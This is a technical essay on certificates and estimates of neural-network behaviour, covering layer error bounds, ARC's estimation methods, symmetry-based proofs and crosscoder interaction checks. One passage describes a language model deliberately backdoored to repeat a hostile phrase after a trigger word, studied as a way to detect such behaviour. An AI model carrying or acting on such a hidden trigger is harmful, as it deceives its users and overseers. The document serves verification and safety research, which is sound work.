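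In the attention table, the worst case comes from checking too little. The weights are fixed, and a longer computation shows that the errors cancel. When a sum depends on the input, however, the worst case can actually occur. Suppose that 100 leftover weights of size 0.01 each multiply an input entry of $+1$ or $-1$. The total is typically about 0.1, but one of the $2^{100}$ possible inputs matches the sign of every weight and brings the total to 1. A certificate that rules out all failures has to allow for that input.

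A certificate of average accuracy can do better if the task defines the inputs as independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about sums of independent quantities, proves that the total in this example exceeds 0.5 in fewer than four in a million cases. The certificate can count those cases as errors, which barely lowers the accuracy it certifies. But this works directly only where the inputs enter the network. After the first layer, every activation depends on many of the same inputs, so the task definition no longer guarantees independence.

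### How errors pass through layers

Let $x_l$ be the true activations after layer $l$, and $\hat{x}_l$ the activations that the explanation predicts. Write $F_l$ for the actual layer and $\hat{F}_l$ for the simplified layer in the explanation. The error after layer $l$ has two parts:

$$x_l - \hat{x}_l = \big[F_l(x_{l-1}) - F_l(\hat{x}_{l-1})\big] + \big[F_l(\hat{x}_{l-1}) - \hat{F}_l(\hat{x}_{l-1})\big].$$

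The first bracket is the old error after it has passed through the layer. The second is the new error from simplifying this layer. If the layer can stretch a difference by at most a factor $\lambda_l$, and the new error is at most $\delta_l$, then the bounds obey

$$\varepsilon_l \le \lambda_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

Suppose the explanation starts without error and $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are the same in every layer. After $h$ layers, the bound is $h\delta$ if $\lambda = 1$, and $\delta(\lambda^h - 1)/(\lambda - 1)$ otherwise.

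| Layers | Independent errors, no stretching | Bound with $\lambda = 1$ | Bound with $\lambda = 1.1$ | Bound with $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2\delta$ | $4\delta$ | $4.6\delta$ | $15\delta$ |
| 48 | $6.9\delta$ | $48\delta$ | $960\delta$ | $2.8 \times 10^{14}\,\delta$ |

A factor of 2 is realistic for random weights, because a large random square matrix that leaves the length of a typical vector unchanged has a largest singular value of about 2, whatever its width. The actual error would usually stay the same size, but the proven bound on it would double at every layer. Transformers add each layer's output to its input, so if the difference between two outputs is at most 0.1 times the difference between the inputs, $\lambda$ is at most 1.1. Certificates for deep networks therefore depend heavily on proving that $\lambda$ is close to 1. If every layer halved differences, the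 bound would never exceed $2\delta$, however deep the network.

With $\lambda = 2$ and 48 layers, a final error below 1 requires $\delta$ below $4 \times 10^{-15}$. This is far smaller than the rounding error of the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, so the explanation would have to reproduce each layer almost perfectly.

A certificate can also reduce its errors by dividing the inputs into smaller groups and bounding each group separately, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Splitting the range of each of 32 activations in half produces $2^{32}$ groups, about 4 billion. Doing the same for 7,168 activations produces about $10^{2{,}158}$. Reducing errors this way therefore brings a certificate closer to enumeration. For a model that reads a million tokens, the certificate could still be far shorter than enumeration and yet impossible to check.

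### Interval bounds

The simplest automatic way to carry errors through a network is interval bound propagation. It stores a lower and an upper limit for every activation and updates these limits layer by layer. If activation $j$ can differ from its middle value by at most $r_j$, then a sum with weights $w_j$ can differ from its middle value by at most

$$r_{\text{out}} = \sum_j |w_j|\, r_j.$$

The method takes about as much computation as running the network once. For a single layer the result is exact, because some combination of activations pushes the sum to its limit. Errors start at the second layer, because the method doesn't track that the first layer's outputs share the same inputs, and so treats them as if they could all reach their limits at the same time.

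Random weights show how the looseness depends on width and depth. Take linear layers whose weights have mean zero and variance $1/d$, so that typical vectors keep their length. The average absolute weight is about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$. Since the formula adds up $d$ of them, every layer multiplies the intervals by about $0.8\sqrt{d}$. After $h$ layers, the method has multiplied them by $(0.8\sqrt{d})^h$. But the product of all $h$ matrices is itself a matrix with entries of variance about $1/d$, so the correct limit on the outputs has grown by only one factor of $0.8\sqrt{d}$. The intervals are therefore too wide by a factor of about

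$$(0.8\sqrt{d})^{\,h-1}.$$

| Layers | Width 32 | Width 7,168 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 92 | 308,000 |
| 48 | about $10^{31}$ | about $10^{86}$ |

The looseness of interval bounds grows as a power of the width at fixed depth, and exponentially with depth at fixed width. Nonlinear functions between the layers change the constant, and verifiers used in practice track some of the dependencies between values that plain intervals leave out. Developers can also train a network against its interval bounds, which tightens them but usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

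Local robustness verifiers have an easier starting point because they cover only a small neighborhood of one input, so their first intervals are tiny. A global certificate must start with the whole input space or cover it with many small neighborhoods. Gross told Filan that earlier verification work mostly combined interval propagation with splitting into cases, and that the newer certificates he was developing would still have to propagate a small ball of error through the network.

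He also described projects that change the network to make proofs about it easier. Some of the residue does nothing useful, so researchers can try to fine-tune the network until that part is small enough to bound, which reduces $\delta$ in the recursion. The rest is harder to remove, because numbers that act as noise in one part of the computation may be important in another.

### Checking that vectors are nearly orthogonal

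This second kind of noise arises when a network represents more things than it has dimensions, so it can't give each one a direction at right angles to all the others. Random directions are a good substitute, because two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions have a dot product, or overlap, of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each vector then adds a little noise when the network reads another.

Small overlaps are easy to expect but take a lot of computation to verify. Gross told Filan that the obvious check takes the dot product of every pair of vectors, and that a substantially faster one seems to require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. For $m$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, the pairwise check takes about $m^2d/2$ multiplications, although the vectors contain only $md$ numbers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 129,280 vectors in 7,168 dimensions, one for each token in its vocabulary,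 which form about 8 billion pairs. Checking them takes about 65,000 multiplications per parameter, as many as multiplying out the attention table, because the two computations are essentially the same.

Small pairwise overlaps also give only a weak bound on combined noise. If the 129,280 vectors were random, a typical overlap would be about 0.012 and the largest just under 0.08. If the network uses 100 of these vectors at once, their combined noise on another vector is typically about 0.12, because overlaps with different signs partly cancel. But a certificate based only on every overlap being below 0.08 can't rule out a total of nearly 8. This is the gap between $\sqrt{n}$ and $n$ again, made wider because the certificate must use the largest overlap instead of the typical one.

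A stronger guarantee would cover whole groups of vectors. A set of vectors has the restricted isometry property if every combination of up to $s$ of them has nearly the length it would have if they were exactly orthogonal. Random vectors have this property with high probability for fairly large $s$. But checking it directly requires going through every group of $s$ vectors, and the number of groups grows exponentially with $s$. Deciding whether an arbitrary set of vectors has the property is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

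Vectors built by a rule avoid this problem, because a short argument about the rule covers all pairs. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a 2026 digest of entries to a contest on estimating network outputs, describes a construction that two teams built independently. It uses 129 sets of 256 mutually orthogonal vectors in 256 dimensions, and guarantees that vectors from different sets overlap by exactly 1/16. Nobody needs to check the roughly 545 million pairs among the 33,024 vectors. The largest overlap among as many random vectors would be more than 0.3.

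Training does not produce such regular arrangements on its own. Gross suggested rearranging a trained network so that parts that happen to work on average would work systematically. He said he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, but he regarded this kind of randomness as one of the biggest problems.

### Treating the residue as random

The bounds so far assume that the residue is arranged in the worst possible way. A natural alternative is to treat it as random and assume that its parts are independent until someone finds a connection between them. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), builds on an algorithm from *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published in 2022. ARC is a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, and it also funded the Max-of-K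 work.

The presumption of independence is a default rule that estimates the average of a product $XY$ by multiplying the averages of $X$ and $Y$ when only those averages are known. If $X$ and $Y$ turn out to depend on some third quantity, we add a correction for this connection. Applied to the sum of $n$ errors, the rule sets every term $\mathbb{E}[e_i e_j]$ with $i \neq j$ to zero and gives $e\sqrt{n}$. A proof has to establish something about all $n(n-1)/2$ of these terms.

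Whether the presumption is accurate depends on the network. Gross and colleagues tested it on the leftover matrices of the model they had studied most closely. They replaced the entries with random ones of the same sizes, multiplied the matrices together, and repeated this 100 times. The largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. For the real matrices it is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher.

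The unexplained errors have some structure. They are larger for larger numbers, and Gross and colleagues suspect that the training data are the cause. When the largest number in a random sequence is high, the second-largest tends to be further below it, so a little noise in the attention does less harm and there is less training pressure to remove it.

The departure from randomness is statistically clear but modest. The random estimate is too low by about 30%, while the certificate that handles the matrices one at a time is too high by a factor of 52. The presumption of independence therefore gives a much better guess here, but it fails as a guaranteed upper bound because its estimate is below the true value. The comparison covers only one model.

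### Estimates that improve with width

ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports that in 2025 the organization refocused its research on one goal, understanding network outputs better than random sampling does. The main result on scale is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers networks with random weights that alternate matrix multiplication with a simple nonlinear function. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve, given the network's weights.

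Their method never runs the network on an input. It passes an approximate description of the whole distribution of activations from layer to layer. In one version, the description consists of the average activation $\mu$ of every neuron and the table $\Sigma$ of covariances, which record how pairs of neurons vary together. A weight matrix $W$ changes them exactly as follows:

$$\mu \to W\mu, \qquad \Sigma \to W \Sigma W^{\top}.$$

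At the nonlinear function, the method approximates the activations as Gaussian with this $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and computes new averages and covariances. More elaborate versions also track how groups of three or four neurons vary together. Wu and colleagues call the size of the largest groups tracked the order, $k$. Leaving out everything above order $k$ means presuming that larger groups have no further dependence that matters.

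If activations are independent with standard deviation $s$, the covariance rule gives their sum with weights $w_j$ a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. An interval bound instead adds up the absolute values $|w_j|$. With random weights of variance $1/d$, the standard deviation stays at $s$ from layer to layer, while intervals grow by a factor of $0.8\sqrt{d}$ at each layer.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial nonlinear functions, the mean squared error of their estimate falls at least as fast as $1/d^k$. Their experiments with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, showed the same trend at large widths. The estimate improves with more neurons because each one contributes a smaller share of each sum in the next layer, so the distribution of those sums comes closer to a bell curve.

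Random sampling needs about $1/\tau^2$ runs to reach a typical error $\tau$, and each run takes about $d^2$ operations, for a total of about $d^2/\tau^2$. The best version of the new method needs about $d/\tau^2$ operations, provided that $\tau^2$ is no larger than about $1/d^2$, so its advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width. At order 3, doubling the width makes the computation about eight times longer and the mean squared error eight times smaller. Sampling would need 32 times as many operations as before to achieve the same improvement.

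The simplest version, order 1, tracks only the averages and a single number for the overall variance. It takes about $d^2$ operations per layer, which is proportional to the number of parameters, and its mean squared error falls as $1/d$ when the network gets wider. One would want both properties in a certificate whose length is measured relative to the model. Order 2 already takes about $d^3$ operations per layer, which grows faster than the parameter count.

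These gains depend on which quantities are treated as independent. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so approximating it crudely adds little error in a wide network. But a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, does not shrink with width. When Wu and colleagues removed the steps that handle such terms with extra care, the error stopped falling with width.

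### Depth remains a problem

Depth, unlike width, increases the error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most a constant times $(h/d)^k$, where $h$ is the number of hidden layers and the constant depends only on $k$. Their measurements at a width of 256 roughly agree with this. The error of sampling does not increase with depth.

For networks with one hidden layer, the method is exact. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, its best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With 4 hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With 8 hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once the order reached 4. At small widths it performed poorly, and tracking larger groups of neurons could increase the error.

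If the conjectured formula carries over, the ratio of depth to width is what matters. It is 0.03 for a network with 8 layers and a width of 256, but under 0.01 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its 61 layers. By that measure, current language models have a more favorable shape than the test networks. But the comparison leaves out the effect of training, and a transformer layer is more complicated than the layers in the formula.

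ARC wrote that its methods "break down as the depth grows" and started a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve on them. The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers and a width of 256. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced that the next round would use networks with 32 layers and the same width.

This approach did much worse on deeper networks. *A technique census of Phase 1*, compiled with the help of a language model, reports one contestant's finding that the order-3 method's advantage over sampling fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. Each doubling of depth multiplied the error by a larger factor, first 3.1, then 7.9, then 11.8. If these are mean squared errors, the last increase exceeds the eightfold growth the conjectured formula predicts. The order-4 method ran out of memory at 16 layers.

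Contestants' explanations match the layer recursion. One team found that errors in the estimated averages neither grow nor shrink as they pass through a layer, so they accumulate over all 32 layers, as they do in the recursion when $\lambda = 1$. Another found that neurons close to the threshold of the nonlinear function tend to cross it together, and that this tendency makes activations less independent with depth, even when the weights are random. A method that treats the neurons separately misses this dependence.

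Among the entries with published methods, refined forms of sampling did best. The contestants with the highest scores did not publish their methods, so the contest doesn't show that sampling is the best approach at this depth. Wu and colleagues believe it is possible to find a sampling-free method whose error does not grow with depth. ARC conjectures more generally that, for any architecture and any desired precision, some method based on the weights does at least as well as sampling on random networks.

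### From a bound to an estimate

Replacing worst-case assumptions with independence produces an estimate instead of a proven bound. A certificate's bound $b$ is never higher than the true score, but an estimate can be too high or too low, and the computation can't be used to tell which. A short estimate therefore doesn't count as a short proof, and it has no tightness in the sense that certificates do.

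Wu and colleagues prove their theorem for random networks as a group. If the mean squared error over random networks is $\tau^2$, then at most 1% of them can have an error larger than $10\tau$. This doesn't establish whether a particular network belongs to that 1%. Ruling that out would take further computation on its weights, such as the pairwise checks that the presumption of independence was meant to avoid.

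Training also selects weights for their joint effect, so a trained network is not a random draw. The four-standard-deviation result shows that some of this selection can remain in matrices that look like noise. This can be a serious problem for a certificate meant to exclude rare failures. In the earlier example with 100 small weights, an estimate based on independence correctly gives a typical total of 0.1. The typical total would be the same if training had arranged the weights so that one particular input triggers a harmful response, so the estimate cannot rule out that failure.

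ARC's method starts from bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them. According to ARC, certain complicated departures can matter much more in a trained network. Tracking all of them would take too much computation, since the number of groups of $k$ neurons grows as $d^k$. ARC suspects that an estimator could instead receive "advice" that identifies the important ones and is updated at each training step. This advice might, for instance, be a structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC regards such a distribution as an efficient compression of the weights, but doubts that the idea works exactly as stated. For example, if the network first computes a function of its weights that is hard to invert, the estimator might need a compressed description of that function's output instead.

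## Nonlinear layers and the number of feature interactions to check

The Max-of-K networks have no MLP, but in most language models the MLPs contain the majority of the parameters. Gross told Filan that nonlinear functions, such as those in MLPs, seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress. Researchers have found short proofs about the MLPs of small networks that do arithmetic, a highly symmetric task. The closest thing to a general method for language models describes each input by a short list of features and checks how pairs of features interact. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so this check can take more computation than running the model on all its training data.

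### Why nonlinear functions multiply the cases

Any chain of matrix multiplications is equivalent to multiplication by a single matrix. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that a stack of $h$ linear layers of width $m$ therefore takes only $m^2$ numbers to describe, however deep it is. A nonlinear function between the layers prevents this merging, so the description takes $hm^2$ numbers.

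The nonlinear function also makes the effect of one part of the input depend on the others. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, such as "this text is in French". Suppose feature A adds 3 to a neuron's input, B subtracts 2 and C subtracts 4. The neuron applies ReLU, so a negative total becomes zero. A alone raises the neuron's output from 0 to 3. If B is also present, A raises the output only to 1. If C is present, the output is 0 with or without A. In a linear layer, A would always add the same amount, so a proof could examine each feature once and add up the results.

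There are far too many combinations of features to examine each one. A list of 1,536 features, of which 20 are active at a time, allows about $2 \times 10^{45}$ combinations. We can also count cases by neuron, since each ReLU neuron is either on or off and the layer is linear once we know which are on. But a layer with 512 neurons can have up to $2^{512}$ on/off patterns. Gross told Filan that multiplying out a large network's matrices isn't that bad, but that the nonlinear functions between them make the task basically equivalent to running the network on every input.

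A shorter certificate needs a reason why many of these cases come out the same.

### Modular addition as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues found such a reason in networks that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Each network has one layer with 512 neurons and a fixed attention pattern that weights both numbers equally. The team trained 151 networks from different random seeds, long enough to answer all 3,481 possible sums correctly. Earlier researchers had worked out what the MLP receives and what it produces, but they had established the connection between the two only by running the MLP on every input.

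These networks represent each number $a$ as a point on a circle, at the angle $ka$, where the frequency $k$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. The network the team studied most closely uses four frequencies. Averaging the points for $a$ and $b$ gives a point in the direction $k(a+b)/2$ or in the opposite direction. The answer depends on $k(a+b)$, so the MLP has to double the angle.

Each neuron $i$ has an input phase $\phi_i$, which determines the angles it responds to. The phase of its output weights is almost exactly $2\phi_i$. For one frequency, the MLP's contribution to the score of answer $c$ is, up to scale,

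$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi_i\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi_i).$$

This has the same form as estimating the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron provides one rectangle, with width $w_i$ and the height of the curve at $\phi_i$. The exact area is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

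which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

The proof has to bound the difference between the rectangles and the true area. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, whatever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are. At a distance $t$ from $\phi_i$, the rectangle's height is therefore off by at most $2t$. If $R_i$ is the interval that rectangle $i$ covers, the total error is at most

$$2\sum_i \int_{R_i} |\phi-\phi_i|\,d\phi.$$

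This expression depends only on the phases and widths of the neurons, so one calculation covers every input and every answer. A second term accounts for the small differences between the output phases and $2\phi_i$. Yip and colleagues write $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$ and apply the bound to the $|x|/2$ term, because the $x/2$ term is linear and easy to compress.

Running the MLP on every input takes about 3,481 multiplications per weight. Computing the new bound takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers. It therefore stays within the target Gross set for datasets, which is one pass over the weights and one over the inputs.

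The actual error is 3% to 5% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. The bound is 48% to 70%, which is loose but still informative, because only a bound of 100% or more would be vacuous. Most of the gap has the same cause as in the attention table. Some rectangles overestimate the area and their neighbors underestimate it, so the errors partly cancel, but the proof adds up the absolute values of the errors. Gross told Filan that the team knows which points on the curve the network uses, but not why those points give such a good approximation.

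If the neurons were evenly spaced around the circle, doubling their number would halve the width of each rectangle and so halve the total error bound. Interval bounds, by contrast, get looser as the network gets wider. But the real spacing is uneven. At one frequency, the gaps between neighboring phases average 0.054, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Yip and colleagues trained networks of only one width, so their experiments don't show whether training a wider network would space its neurons evenly.

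The calculation also ignores the biases, the path that bypasses the MLP, and a weaker second frequency that most neurons respond to. For some pairs of numbers, the averaged point lies close to the center of the circle, where the main signal nearly vanishes, and the second frequency helps keep the right answer's score above the others. A formula based on the main signal alone accounts for 86% of the variance in the scores, while a formula without these weak spots accounts for 98%. A certificate for the network's accuracy would have to bound all the omitted terms, which Yip and colleagues leave to future work.

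The explanation also doesn't fit every network equally well. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. The team computed bounds for each frequency in these 100 networks. The measured errors were small in 82% of cases, and in those cases the median bound was 47% of the size of the integral.

### Group operations and the shared symmetry

A related study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), bounds the accuracy of whole networks on a task from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of an object. Addition modulo 59 is equivalent to combining rotations of a circle. The study mainly used the group $S_5$, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings,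 $x$ and $y$, and must identify the single reordering with the same effect as both together. There are 14,400 possible inputs.

The team trained 100 networks with one hidden layer and found that many use a small set of vectors that each reordering only rearranges. In one common case, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of these vectors, so at least 25 in total. Changing $x$ and $y$ rearranges the neurons' contributions without changing their sum. In an idealized network with exactly this structure, the right answer therefore leads by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, and a single run is enough to find that margin.

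The certificate bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from those of the idealized one. It counts an input as correct if the idealized lead is larger than this bound. For $m$ neurons and a group of $|G|$ elements, the length of enumeration grows as $m|G|^3$ and the length of the certificate as $m|G|^2$. For $S_5$ this could in principle save up to 120-fold, but in practice the certificate took 0.75 seconds and enumeration 2.20 seconds, a threefold difference. The saving over enumeration grows in proportion to the size of the group, but so does the certificate's length relative to the model, because the simplified network has about $3m|G|$ weights.

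The certificate proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and gave 0% for roughly half, although enumeration gave an average of 100%. In many of the networks where it failed, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a specific departure from their explanation. Some networks lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a quantity that should be the same for all pairs varied. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average certified accuracy was 91.7%. A certificate based on an earlier explanation, which described individual neurons but not how they combine, gave 0% for every network.

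Gross told Filan that essentially the same symmetry is behind both studies. In modular addition, changing the input shifts where the integral around the circle starts. The curve is periodic, so the area under a full period is the same from any starting point. With a finite number of unevenly spaced neurons, this is only approximately true, and the difference is the integration error. In the idealized $S_5$ network, the rearrangement is exact. In both studies, the proof needs to evaluate the nonlinear function for only one representative case, and it hardly matters which nonlinear function the network uses.

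Both tasks come from the mathematics of symmetry, so the networks' symmetry is unsurprising. Gross hopes to find a looser symmetry in language models, which may, for example, treat synonyms alike. He suggested that a proof could merge inputs that differ only in the capitalization of a word, but expected most interpretations more complicated than this to make the bound useless. Yip and colleagues call the method "highly labour intensive" and say it needs automated tools to have any practical use.

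### A certificate built from a crosscoder

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (Manning-Coe et al., 2026) describes how to build a certificate automatically from a crosscoder, a trained dictionary that describes a network's activations at many layers with a single list of features. Only a few of these features are active for each token. If $u$ lists the feature strengths, the crosscoder approximates the activations at layer $l$ as $D_l u$, where $D_l$ is a matrix with one column for each feature.

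The certificate stores the list $u$ for every token in a dataset. Finding these lists requires running the network on all the data, but this search doesn't count towards the certificate's length. A wrong list makes the bound worse but can't make the proof invalid.

The checker first uses $u$ to reconstruct the last layer's activations and computes the loss they would give. This is how well the model would perform if the crosscoder were perfect. The checker then compares the reconstruction of the first layer with the actual input to get a starting error $\varepsilon_0$. Finally, it has to bound how this error changes on the way to the last layer. With $F_l$ for layer $l$, the recursion from the previous section gives

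$$\varepsilon_l \le \lambda_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \big\|F_l(D_{l-1}u) - D_l u\big\|.$$

Computing the last term separately for every token would save nothing, because it means running each layer on all the data. Manning-Coe and colleagues therefore introduce a function $g_v(u_v)$ for each feature $v$, which predicts what that feature contributes to the next layer regardless of the others. This splits the new error into two parts:

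$$\big\|F_l(D_{l-1}u) - D_l u\big\| \le \Big\|F_l(D_{l-1}u) - \sum_v g_v(u_v)\Big\| + \Big\|\sum_v g_v(u_v) - D_l u\Big\|.$$

One part involves each feature separately, so the checker can build a table for each feature once and look up the values for each token. The other part, the interaction term, is zero if the layer's output for a combination of features is the sum of its outputs for the individual features.

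In an MLP, the simplest way to bound the interaction term is to assume that one feature dominates each neuron. The feature that contributes most to the neuron's input determines $g$, and every other active feature counts as an error. This resembles the cubic certificate for Max-of-K, in which one token determines the answer and the rest only interfere. ReLU never changes its output by more than its input changes, so the error that feature $j$ causes through neuron $k$ is at most

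$$\big\|(W_{\text{out}})_k\big\| \cdot \big|u_j\,(W_{\text{in}} D_{l-1} e_j)_k\big|.$$

The first factor is the size of the weights that carry the neuron's output to the next activations, and the second is the amount that feature $j$ adds to the neuron's input. Their product, divided by a typical activation size, is the paper's measure of interaction. In the earlier example with A and B, A dominates with a contribution of 3. The allowed error is 2, and the actual error is also 2 because the output is 1 instead of 3.

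Filan asked why it is enough to check pairs of features, when three or more could interact in some unusual way. Gross replied that the proof can add up the errors from all the non-dominant features, so the bound stays valid whatever the combination. Checking larger sets tightens the bound but lengthens the proof. The proof could also treat each feature on its own, but then it couldn't use the fact that one feature is stronger than the others. With 100 active features, it would have to count 99 as errors, each as large as it gets when it is the strongest. He suggested using pairs by default and checking triples only where the measure shows that three features interact.

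### How strongly the features interact

Manning-Coe and colleagues ran their main experiments on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model that writes simple children's stories. They trained crosscoders on it with 1,536 features, twice the model's width. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature provided on average 30% of the total input to a neuron, measured in absolute values. In the proof, that feature's contribution counts as the explanation and the other 70% counts as error.

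The team then trained the crosscoder with an added penalty on the non-dominant contributions. This raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, which measures how far the reconstructed activations are from the real ones. A stronger penalty raised the share to 80%, leaving the unwanted contributions a quarter as large as the dominant one, but increased reconstruction loss by 20%. The strongest penalty raised the share to 92%, with a 25% increase in loss.

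Stronger penalties do more damage than the reconstruction loss indicates. The paper also measures fidelity, which is 1 if replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged, and 0 if the result is as bad as removing the layer's MLP. In the second layer, the penalty that gave an 80% share halved fidelity. A milder penalty gave a better compromise in that layer. With it, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without a penalty.

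Fidelity also fell with depth in the four-layer model, from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, where the features recover little of what the MLP does. The bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. A whole-model certificate would also need interaction terms for attention and for layer normalization, the step that rescales activations between layers. The paper includes a partial analysis of attention, and only a few pairs of features interact strongly in the examples shown. It does not yet include an analysis of layer normalization.

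The tradeoff between the dominant feature's share and the reconstruction loss looked much the same across the Pythia language models, which share one design and range from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The paper describes this range as three orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 70. The result is mildly encouraging, because the features could have become harder to separate in larger models. But the comparison doesn't measure how tight a certificate would be, which also depends on how errors accumulate from layer to layer.

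The same penalty failed on the modular addition network, where the reconstruction loss rose steeply once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine component, and a certificate that treats all but one component as error can't use the way they combine. The integration proof works because it describes exactly how they combine, so strong interactions don't by themselves rule out a short proof.

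Interactions may also matter most in the cases that a safety certificate is meant to exclude. Manning-Coe and colleagues examined a version of the TinyStories model trained to repeat a hostile phrase after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the hostile tokens showed much stronger interactions than typical tokens, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on such text. A large interaction term could therefore help detect this behavior, but it also loosens the bound on the same inputs.

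### When checking pairs takes longer than running the model

Let $D$ be the number of tokens in the dataset, $N$ the number of parameters that the model uses per token, $n$ the number of features, $d$ the width and $v$ the vocabulary size. Gross gave Filan a rough formula for the length of a crosscoder certificate if features don't interact in more complicated ways:

$$D\,d\,v + n^2 N.$$

The first term is the work of turning each token's features into predictions. The second is the work of checking pairs, which takes about one forward pass of the model per pair. The baseline, running the model on the whole dataset, takes about $DN$ operations. Checking pairs therefore takes less work than the baseline only if $n^2 < D$.

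The values in the following table are calculated from this formula rather than measured, assuming a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. The last two columns compare the work of checking all pairs or all triples to the work of one pass over the data.

| Features | Pairs ($n^2$) | Pairs, relative to one pass | Triples, relative to one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | $6.3 \times 10^{8}$ | 0.00004 | 1 |
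| 1 million | $10^{12}$ | 0.07 | 67,000 |
| 4 million | $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ | 1.1 | 4.3 million |
| 30 million | $9 \times 10^{14}$ | 60 | 1.8 billion |

The advantage disappears at about 4 million features, where checking pairs takes as long as running the model on all the data. With 30 million, it takes 60 times as long. For triples, the limit is only about 25,000 features. Counting each pair once instead of twice halves the values in the third column, and counting each triple once divides those in the last column by six, but neither changes the conclusion. A larger dataset doesn't help much either. With the 32 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the limit for pairs rises from 3.9 million to 5.7 million features.

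The first term limits the saving even if no features interact. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, $dv$ is about 930 million operations per token, compared with 49 billion active parameters. A crosscoder certificate could therefore be at most about 53 times shorter than running the model on the data, which is far short of Gross's target.

How the comparison changes with scale depends on how many features a larger model needs. Suppose the dataset and the parameter count both double, which makes the baseline four times as long. If the number of features stays the same, the work of checking pairs only doubles, and the certificate gains an advantage. If the number of features grows by 41%, the checking work and the baseline grow at the same rate. If the number of features doubles, checking pairs takes eight times as long and the advantage shrinks by half. Pairwise checking therefore becomes more attractive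 with scale only if the number of features grows more slowly than the square root of the dataset's size.

The experiments so far have used small dictionaries. With 1,536 features there are about 2.4 million pairs, and the TinyStories dataset contains 2.1 million stories, each many tokens long. Checking pairs would take less work than running the model on the dataset, but the bounds are vacuous. Gross expected this, telling Filan that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the number of features was close to the number of data points. If so, a useful certificate of this kind would be far too long, because with as many features as tokens, checking pairs would take as much work as 15 trillion passes over the data.

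Gross raised this possibility himself. During the interview, he and Filan tried to work out which term would be larger, but they didn't settle the question. Gross said it would be "slightly embarrassing" if the crosscoder saved no computation over brute force, "which might be the case". He also hoped that understanding the interactions better would make it possible to check far fewer than $n^2$ pairs.

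Even the longest of these certificates is far shorter than an enumeration of all possible inputs. Checking the pairs among 30 million features takes about $10^{15}$ forward passes, and checking triples takes about $3 \times 10^{22}$, while enumeration takes about $10^{5.1\text{ million}}$ for a context length of one million tokens. But the crosscoder certificate covers only the inputs in its dataset, because it stores a list of features for each one. Storing a list for every possible input would make the certificate grow exponentially again. A version for all inputs would have to handle large groups of them together, as the Max-of-K certificate does when it reduces every sequence to a few pure ones.

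## What complexity theory says about the longest certificates

The certificates described so far came from studying particular networks, and researchers may well find better ones. Complexity theory addresses the broader question of whether every transformer, trained or not, has a short certificate for every true claim about its behavior. If inputs can be arbitrarily long, the answer is no, and some transformers need certificates that grow exponentially with a power of the network's size. If the context length is fixed, the answer is also no unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

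### Deciding whether a network accepts anything

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that reads a sequence of symbols and either accepts or rejects it. At each position, an attention head looks only at the position with the highest score, and a fixed rule picks the first or the last if several tie. This is called unique hard attention. The network has a fixed size, but its input can have any length. The problem is to decide from the weights whether the network accepts at least one input.

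Many safety claims have this form. If "accept" means that the input triggers a dangerous behavior, then "the network accepts nothing" means that no input triggers it.

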